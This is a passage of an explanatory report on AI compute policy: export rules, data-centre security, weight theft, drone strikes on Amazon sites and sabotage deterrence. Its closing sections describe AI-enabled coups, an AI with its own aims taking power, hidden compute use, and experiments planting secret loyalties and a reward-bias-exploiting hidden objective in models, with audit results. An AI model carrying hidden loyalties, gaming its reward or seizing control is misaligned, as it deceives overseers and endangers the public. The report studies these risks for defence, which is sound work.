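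A national data centre is harder to cut off, because chips that a government owns keep working for years, but new deliveries still depend on the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the November rule, lets the commerce secretary add any country to the five that now need licences, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department also threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and to lower their status in the export control system.

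Pooling compute spreads the cost, but members can lose access if they fall out with the others. Britain helped pay for the European Union's Galileo satellite navigation system, then lost access to its encrypted signal for governments and armed forces after Brexit. Sharing compute also gives spies more places to break in, since a breach in one member's data centre could expose every member's work.

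### Carnegie's cost model

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more of the world's AI compute, so they built a financial model to find out what attracts companies that build data centres. They used it to estimate how much a new 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries would be worth to a large technology company. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, a data centre of that size would hold about 48,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 120,000 H100s.

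The model adds up twelve years of rental income, subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity and taxes, and adds an estimate of the business's value at the end. It discounts future money at about 6% a year. For an American site, the result is roughly $10 billion, and the table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that.

| Setback for an American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
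| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that speed matters most. The United Arab Emirates ranks first because a typical project there takes about 22 months from approval to the first running chips, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The main ranking excludes the effects of the 2026 war with Iran. If the war delayed Emirati projects by six months and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would drop from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind. A longer war would put them 7.8% behind.

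The cost of delay follows almost entirely from the discount rate. Receiving $10 billion of value a year later, at 6%, costs

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = $566 million,

which is very close to the model's result. At 3%, a year's delay would cost only about 3% of the value, probably less than a doubling of electricity prices. The model may also understate the cost for an AI developer, which could lose customers to a faster competitor.

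The country rankings are less certain. The model assumes that in every country a chip initially rents for $10 an hour, is busy 70% of the time and lasts four years. But a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, more than twice the Emirates' lead. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked cloud prices for an older generation of chips, most countries were within 10% of each other, but prices in South Korea were 23% higher. If that premium applied to all of a site's revenue, it would easily outweigh South Korea's slow construction.

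### The proposed coalition

The model estimates the value of one data centre at a time to its owner, so it can't show that a coalition would make anyone more secure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue separately that it would. They expect local opposition and shortages of grid capacity to limit construction in the United States. The Gulf states can't replace the United States, because together they generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth as much. Allies could supply sites, power and capital, and spreading data centres among them would make an attack on any one site less damaging.

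One proposal is for a loose network led by the United States. Members would speed up security reviews of each other's investments, agree on common rules for testing powerful models, and do safety research together. They might also get preferential access to chips, as some countries would have under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, but members would negotiate the terms.

The proposal is weakest on the risk that worries allies most, which is that Washington will later cut them off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call doubts about American reliability understandable, and answer that American technology is indispensable. This explains why an ally might have to join, but it doesn't protect the ally from a cutoff. A binding promise of notice before any suspension, or a copy of the model weights held in the ally's territory, would protect allies better, though American developers would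 be reluctant to hand over weights.

### Hosting gives the host power over the United States

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) looks at foreign data centres from the American perspective. It's the first paper of a nine-month project, so it sets out risks without yet estimating how likely they are. The project is funded by Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and Google has a commercial interest in where it can build data centres.

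Brookings identifies four dangers in placing compute abroad. Spies could steal model weights or tamper with a system. Even a friendly host's laws could compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The host could use its control over the site as leverage in a dispute. An enemy could also attack the building, as Iran did to Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its safety.

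The two papers conflict most directly over leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tell potential hosts that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give them something like the power of oil exporters, if they could credibly threaten to switch it off. Brookings warns the United States about the same power. A democratic host may be less likely to use that power, but US allies also have disputes with Washington over trade and defence. Carrying out the threat would hurt the host, since companies would hesitate to build there again, but the threat would be hard to ignore while spare compute was scarce.

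Brookings suggests deciding which computing work can be done where. Inference benefits from being near the user, because data takes less time to travel, while training can happen almost anywhere. Companies could therefore train models at home and run the finished ones abroad. This would protect their experiments and unreleased models better than the models they sell, because they have to copy a model's weights to every site that runs it. A stricter policy could keep the newest models at home and send abroad only those whose theft would do less harm.

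### What the Emirates agreed to, and what they got

The United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025. Its centrepiece was a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would be its main users. Filled with Blackwell chips, the campus would hold about 6 million H100-equivalents, equal to 30% of the world total at the end of 2025. In return, the Emirates promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

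In July 2026 the Bureau lifted the licence requirement on advanced chips for a list of approved recipients (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026).

| Recipient in the Emirates | Terms |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed, but state-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
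| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed, with no expiry date |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, but the Bureau intends to review applications favourably |
| Anyone else | Licence needed, unless the Commerce Department adds them to the list |

The Emirati armed forces can therefore import Nvidia's best chips without asking the US government for permission each time. The Bureau's stated reasons include the country's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States, which the Bureau values at over $1 trillion.

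G42 has to become an American company by April 2027 or apply again. The Bureau doesn't explain what becoming American would involve, but it would presumably include moving the headquarters. US officials had long worried about G42's ties to China, and the company agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The July terms control who receives the chips but set no limit on quantity and no technical security standard for the data centres. When the Bureau considers a new commercial applicant, it looks at the company's record and its ability to comply. The Bureau also has an export control officer in the country.

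The recipient and every end user must be on the list. This requirement probably doesn't cover a company that rents chips from Microsoft or G42, because the Bureau traditionally treated cloud customers as buyers of a service. An approved operator could therefore probably rent chips to a customer the US government hadn't vetted, as long as it broke no other rule.

### How the November rule treats the Gulf

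The November rule kept the exception for preapproved entities in the Emirates, according to Holland & Knight. This exception is narrower than the exemption in Malaysia or Singapore, which is open to any American company. Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave, for example, are American but were not on the July list for the Emirates.

The rule also narrows what approved companies can do with their chips. According to the Federal Register, approval does not override licence requirements based on a chip's use or user, and the new limit on remote access is one of these requirements. G42 would therefore need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about 1/8,000 of the planned campus's capacity. The limit doesn't stop Emirati agencies from using the chips for domestic surveillance, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues list as a risk of relying on the Gulf.

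Saudi Arabia made its own AI agreement with Trump in May 2025 but has been treated less favourably than the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Saudi state-backed company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirati company G42 got the same allowance, but the July 2026 exemption covered only the Emirates. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores licence requirements for several existing country groups, one of which has long included Saudi Arabia. The exemption for American companies in the five newly restricted countries doesn't extend to those groups.

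According to Holland & Knight, chip designers headquartered in Israel can't become "authorized" under the rule, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have the Bureau's approval. Designers headquartered in the Emirates, a much newer American partner, could qualify because the Bureau moved the country into a more trusted group in July.

### AUKUS: easy access to chips, harder access to laboratories

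Australia and Britain belong to AUKUS, a 2021 defence pact with the United States that covers nuclear-powered submarines and advanced technologies such as AI. Unlike the Emirates, they can buy Nvidia's advanced chips for their data centres without a destination licence, because the November rule ended the worldwide licence requirement and neither country is among the destinations that still need one. The limit on serving Chinese customers applies to their data centres too.

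Getting into American laboratories is harder. The British and Australian governments are not among the 24 organisations with memoranda for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, and the laboratories can still turn away British and Australian researchers. A March 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, argued that US laboratory agreements shut out the AUKUS allies, but the public terms are less restrictive than that. The memoranda don't ban allies, and Trump's order launching the mission called for officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration.

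Britain is better placed than Australia to get access to American compute, because a 1958 treaty lets it exchange information on nuclear weapons design with the United States. Australia has no equivalent arrangement. British weapons scientists have worked with Los Alamos and Livermore for decades, but the treaty doesn't give them general use of American AI systems.

The Pentagon's contracts with AI developers pose a similar difficulty. British and Australian units aren't parties to them, so their governments normally have to make their own agreements with the developers and approve their own secure clouds. In a joint operation, an Australian planner could be unable to use the model on an American colleague's screen. Australia has started to address the cloud problem. In 2024 it agreed to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion to build and run a top-secret cloud that will keep the data in Australia,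 though the government will still depend on Amazon to operate it.

### Publicly funded compute

Governments also pay for AI computers that researchers can use without renting from a hyperscaler. The largest schemes in the United States, Britain and the European Union are mainly for civilian research.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | National AI Research Resource pilot | AI Research Resource | EuroHPC |
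| Size in H100-equivalents | A few thousand at its launch in 2024 | About 5,400 at Isambard-AI in Bristol, plus smaller systems | About 24,000 at JUPITER in Germany, plus smaller systems |
| Who can apply | Researchers and teachers based in the United States | Researchers and some small companies based in Britain | Researchers and companies in the EU and associated countries |
| Screening | Project review, with separate secure systems for sensitive data | Project and eligibility review | Project and eligibility review, with a focus on civilian uses |

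None of these schemes could compete with a leading developer. Running at 30% of peak speed, JUPITER would need more than two years to train a model like Grok 4, and Isambard-AI would need nearly ten years. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found in June 2026 that, more than a year after the announcement, construction had not begun. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running about as many chips as one gigafactory would have.

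The screening is much lighter than for a classified cloud. A review of the project and the applicant's employer may catch an obvious weapons programme, but it would probably miss a researcher who passed results to a foreign army. The damage would usually be small, because each project gets only part of a machine for a limited time.

These computers are more useful as a reserve for inference. Isambard-AI has enough chips for most military uses short of training a frontier model, and the British government could reassign them in an emergency without asking an American cloud company. The government would first have to secure the building for classified work, and it would have to rely on open-weight models unless a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic agreed to supply its weights.

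## How well are data centres and model weights protected from theft and attack?

An outside attacker may want to copy a model's weights, read the data that customers send to it, tamper with the hardware or stop the data centre from working. A defence against one of these attacks may not prevent the others, and may make them easier. For example, keeping the weights at more sites protects the service against a fire but gives a thief more places to steal them from.

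To protect weights, an operator mainly has to stop someone from copying a very large file out of the data centre. Customer data is harder to protect because even a single small document, such as a list of targets, can be worth stealing. To protect this data, operators rely on encryption and on keeping each customer's work separate.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that an adversary could tamper with a data centre's cables, cooling equipment or power supplies before installation, and that AI data centres depend on some parts made in China. Operators therefore have to check their suppliers as well as their visitors. An attacker who only wants to shut down a data centre doesn't have to get inside, and the best protection against such an attack is often spare capacity elsewhere.

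### Why large files are harder to steal

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Copying that much data over a network takes time, so the operator may notice the theft while it is happening.

A terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits per second, but 93 days if the operator limits outgoing traffic to a million bits per second.

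But a working model has to send out its answers. The ten thousand agents in the earlier example write 500,000 tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, that is 16 million bits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in six days. A limit on outgoing data loose enough for the agents would not stop a patient thief unless the operator also checked what was being sent. This may be why the experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

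The size of the weights also does little to stop someone from carrying them out on a portable drive, so RAND's stricter standards ban devices near them. Size doesn't protect ideas either, since an engineer can remember a better way to train a model. According to a later RAND report, these algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. The report identifies 44 ways to steal them, compared with 38 for weights.

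### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report also introduced a scale that both developers and the people drafting security standards now use. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes all the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with more than a password |
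| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, all sensitive uses logged |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights cut off from all outside networks; eight layers |

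RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, who estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods. RAND then generally placed a defence at the lowest security level where the attack it prevents becomes feasible. The scale therefore rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some believed SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

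Reaching a security level doesn't make a system safe from repeated attempts. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND left out attacks that corrupt a model or shut down the service, so one drone could still cut the power to a data centre with an excellent rating.

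### What developers claim and what outsiders find

Developers publicly claim fairly modest levels of protection. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It said the controls were meant to keep the weights from criminal groups and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a major state or a sophisticated insider. In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker. Both claims would put the companies around SL2 or SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework referred directly to RAND's levels that year, but as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities.

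Outsiders can't easily check companies' claims about their security. Most reviewers have studied the industry as a whole, using interviews and published standards, without testing any particular company. IAPS consulted 21 experts and concluded that AI data centres were not on track to withstand attacks by the most advanced states. It expects companies to spend too little on security because some of the harm from a breach falls on their competitors and their country. Making governments responsible for security wouldn't necessarily solve this, since foreign hackers often break into high-security government systems too.

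In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops and other hardware, though this is becoming less common. A company that allows this doesn't meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. However, RAND's report on algorithmic insights suggests that most frontier developers may already follow many of the practices at the lower security levels. Both could be true of the same company, which could follow many of these practices and still leave its weights exposed through a single copy on a laptop.

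Companies had no common standard to meet, which is part of the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes the sites that train frontier models as a distinct kind of facility, with enough value in one place to attract foreign states and sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps and makes basic recommendations.

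More detailed standards are being developed. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of requirements for the highest security level. They belong to a task force with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop lists talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Customers such as the Pentagon could write a standard into contracts, though somebody would still have to inspect the data centres.

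### What the most secure design gives up

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claimed that operators could build an SL5 facility with proven technology. The two statements concern different systems. In 2024 RAND doubted that anyone could defend an internet-connected system with off-the-shelf products, while the 2026 report proposes a special building that only runs models that have already been trained.

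The design divides the facility into compartments and connects them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Each component has as few features as possible, because every feature is another possible target for an attacker. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that each component's design meets its specification.

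In exchange, users have to accept limited outside connections, software that is hard to change and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use.

These restrictions would be awkward for an army. The official who complained about GenAI.mil wanted models that could reach an inbox and other programs, a kind of connection this design limits. Fixed software would also make it hard to follow the Pentagon's order to adopt new commercial models within 30 days. The design suits intelligence analysis better, because the documents are already inside a closed network and secrecy is worth some delay.

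An inference centre of this kind also protects only the copies of the model inside it. The developer still has to train the model on another cluster, where researchers constantly change the software, and may sell the same model through ordinary clouds. A thief would target the least protected copy. The centre is therefore most useful when the model is exclusive to the government or when the users' data matters more than the weights. RAND urges interested parties to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim that the technology is ready still needs a practical test.

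### The theft at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved data-centre technology, not model weights. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software of the supercomputing data centres where Google trains large models.

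During this period a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential backers that it could replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He didn't tell Google about either company. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's ID card to make it look as if he was at the office when he was in China.

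In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jurors took only three hours, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, although the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

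On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

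The ex-Google engineer's sentence of a year in prison was light. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Another engineer, who took more than 3,600 files, including designs for detecting missile launches, got 46 months after pleading guilty to one count (the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). The stakes in the two cases differed, but a year in prison is unlikely to deter someone who expects to found a valuable company.

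The court established that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he was a spy. It is more worrying for security that an employee whose theft the judge called feeble could copy files from one of the world's richest technology companies for a year, since a competent foreign intelligence service would presumably do better.

### Leaks and break-ins

By early 2024, RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The first was Meta's in 2023 and the second was Mistral's in early 2024. Meta's weights appeared online while the company was sharing them with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Neither leak seems to have involved hackers breaking into a data centre, and a developer's own security is of limited use once other organisations hold copies of its weights.

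Known break-ins at AI companies have mostly exposed information other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal systems and, according to press reports a year later, read staff discussions about the company's technology but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI didn't notify the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government (IAPS). That is hard for a company to judge by itself, and without a report the government could not compare the incident with others.

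In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing users' chats. That November OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken the names and email addresses of some of its developer customers from Mixpanel, an outside company that analysed use of OpenAI's website. Neither incident is publicly known to have put model weights at risk, but a foreign intelligence service might find the chats of military staff or contractors more useful than a model.

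None of these cases is a proven theft of frontier weights by a state, but that is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public, and RAND notes that advanced intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

### Distillation

The size of the weights is no protection against distillation, because a competitor who trains on a model's answers only needs an account.

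OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples to pass on the abilities of its R1 reasoning model to smaller models. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times that, which could plausibly make a real difference to its models. The number alleged for DeepSeek is too small to account for much of what its models can do, though a few well-chosen examples can improve a model more than many ordinary ones.

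DeepSeek denied part of the earlier accusation. Its researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text generated by other AI systems. They said this months before Anthropic made its accusation, so their statements don't address it. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. Critics of the American companies replied that those companies had themselves trained on books and websites without permission.

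Anthropic competes with all three developers, and outsiders can't examine the account records behind its allegations. Even if the records are accurate, they can prove only that someone collected the answers, not how much the answers improved a Chinese model, which depends on what happened inside that company. Distillation usually breaks a provider's terms of service, which is not the same as stealing a trade secret. If the accounts were fraudulent, though, this was covert capture in the sense used here, because Anthropic was supplying compute to customers who hid their identities.

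### The drone strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an Amazon data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom’s Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

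Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres. The zones are far enough apart, and their power supplies separate enough, that one accident shouldn't stop them all. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. Amazon had planned for zones to fail independently, but an enemy can hit several at once.

Most of the known disruption was civilian. Banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery all suffered, according to Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Two days after the strikes, Amazon said it expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that some services were still disrupted on 11 March, and that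 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did computing work for the US military.

It is unclear whether the attack hurt the US military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that American forces used Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude and possibly other systems, but disclosed no effect on operations. They could probably have moved that work to another region. Still, armed forces that share a commercial cloud with banks give an enemy a reason to attack it. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action, although the attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians.

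Customers with copies of their data in another region could recover fastest. Keeping such copies is harder where a government requires data to stay in the country. A large AI training cluster is even more vulnerable, because an operator can't easily spread it over three zones. The Indiana campus that Anthropic relies on is thousands of kilometres from any likely enemy. That distance protects it from cheap drones launched abroad, but not from sabotage by people already in the country.

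### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a bid for dominance?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the vulnerability of data centres could be stabilising. They assume that a state with AI far beyond human ability could dominate its rivals, or endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore act before it succeeded. They could covertly interfere with training runs or, if that failed, destroy the data centres and their power supply. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to get far ahead.

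They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because both would be destroyed. They believe something like MAIM is already emerging, but that states need to keep it stable, for example by making clear what would provoke them.

The threat works only if a government notices a dangerous project in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the three authors admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the same difficulty among the limits of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Satellite images of Horinger show when the cooling fans are running, but not whether the chips are training a dangerous model or ranking videos. A government that guesses wrong might miss a dangerous project or start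 a war over a harmless one.

The attack also has to be possible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a critic who had earlier written on the subject with two RAND colleagues, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could carry out the necessary strikes without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage is more feasible, but its effects may not last. By the formula used earlier, a developer that loses half its training compute falls behind by only about three months, and if the weights survive elsewhere, it can resume where it stopped. To keep the developer behind, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly against an enemy that now expected it.

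Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is sceptical of deterrence through mutual sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, looks for changes that could make such deterrence work. A central requirement is a level of progress that other states can detect early enough to stop the project before it produces a smarter-than-human system. Nobody has yet agreed on what that level is.

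Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's AI project as a danger to their survival, so it is better to make such threats part of a stable arrangement. This is a good answer to people who dislike sabotage but a weaker one to people who doubt it would work, because states can make threats they are unable to carry out.

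The Gulf strikes are some evidence for one part of the argument, since a government did attack an American company's data centres with conventional weapons. But Iran was already at war with the United States and hit sites close to its own territory. China would have to consider a peacetime attack on the mainland of the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

Better security would also weaken this kind of deterrence. If an American laboratory could keep out China's best hackers, Beijing could no longer slow a project quietly and would have to choose between attacking it openly and letting it continue.

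## Could an insider, a small group or an AI system take control of compute unnoticed?

Insiders can misuse a data centre without having to break into it. The best-documented misuse involves scientific supercomputers, and the culprits wanted money.

### Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines

In February 2018, Russia's main nuclear research centre, in the closed city of Sarov, confirmed the arrest of two employees for using its supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency, according to Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining*. Miners earn cryptocurrency by having computers solve mathematical problems that verify transactions. The supercomputer could perform about 1,000 trillion calculations per second, roughly what 15 H100s can do at 64-bit precision.

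The centre kept its computers off the internet. IBTimes UK's *Russian nuclear engineers arrested for using one of country's largest supercomputers* reports that its security department noticed immediately when the engineers tried to connect the supercomputer to it. The centre had an interest in looking vigilant, and its statement mentions only an "unsanctioned attempt", so it's unclear whether the engineers mined any cryptocurrency before their arrest.

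In May 2020 hackers attacked nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and Britain. They used stolen academic logins and mined the cryptocurrency Monero, according to *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. In earlier cases an employee had usually been responsible, according to *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency*. The University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline and had to replace every password, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A European team that investigated two of the incidents called them only potentially related, so the attacks may not all have had the same culprits or purpose.

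None of the centres disclosed technical details, so it isn't publicly known how they first noticed the intruders, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. In one case the intruders ran the mining only at night to avoid detection.

These examples are weak evidence of how often such misuse succeeds, because they include only cases that were detected. Mining may also be easier to detect than other misuse, because miners have to send their results to an outside network. An engineer who secretly uses an AI cluster to analyse documents can read the answers on an office screen without sending them over an outside network.

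### How a small group might seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. If a few organisations control the most capable AI, fewer people have to agree. AI could also replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. The group could conceal its preparations by hiding its use of compute or by training a secret loyalty into a model that others rely on.

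Compute is concentrated enough to make the first part of this plausible, but no company dominates. OpenAI, the largest user, had about 11% of the chips that were probably running at the end of 2025. A plotter there would face several rivals with similar resources, as well as courts and armed forces. The plotter would also depend on chips rented from Microsoft, Oracle or CoreWeave, which could switch them off if they had a reason to. Google owns both its chips and its models, so a plotter there would not have that problem.

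Replacing people who might refuse is harder. AI agents can write plans and software, but they can't occupy a ministry, and people still have to load and repair armed drones. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), thinks AI may take a long time to gain control of physical force on a large scale. He expects the danger to arrive sooner, once AI can do AI research by itself and pass a secret loyalty to its successors.

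Plotters may not need much force. Some past coups succeeded with little fighting because soldiers believed the plotters had already won, and AI could help create that impression through propaganda or cyberattacks. A government that had replaced many officials with AI agents would also have fewer people who could disobey an illegal order. It would instead depend on the models' training to make them refuse such orders, but the Pentagon treated possible refusals by Claude as a security risk.

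A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post about the paper on the online forum LessWrong, points out that plotters would also have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily have humans control it. An AI system with its own aims could then take power for itself.

### Would anyone miss the chips?

Whether a group could hide its use of compute depends on how much it needs. The table compares some uses with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

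| Hidden use | H100s needed | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand agents, favourable assumptions | 330 | 0.02% |
| Ten thousand agents, ten times as many chips | 3,300 | 0.2% |
| Training a model like Grok 4 in just over six months | 100,000 | 6% |

Secretly training a frontier model is much harder than secretly running one. Researchers waiting for chips would probably notice if training made 6% of the chips unavailable for half a year, but the 0.02% shortfall from running a model could easily go unnoticed among failed jobs and idle chips.

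A group could avoid a separate training run by tampering with a model the company is training anyway. Giving that model a secret loyalty would take little extra compute.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

A model can favour someone without anyone intending it to. Grok 4, a deployed frontier model, consulted the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions, a case described in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origins. Users discovered it quickly because they could see Grok's searches, but a deliberate loyalty would probably be less visible.

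Researchers have therefore planted hidden behaviours in models to see whether auditors could find them. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers during training. Three teams could examine the model and its training data, as a developer's own auditors would, and all three succeeded after finding a small set of training data that revealed the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

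Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three fairly small models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% when a different politician stood to benefit. In ordinary conversations they behaved almost exactly like the original models.

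Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew which users would trigger it. Once they knew the name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers. Those low rates may be enough, because an auditor can ask many times. Using five techniques, the auditors found the loyalty in five to nine of the 150 answers from each model.

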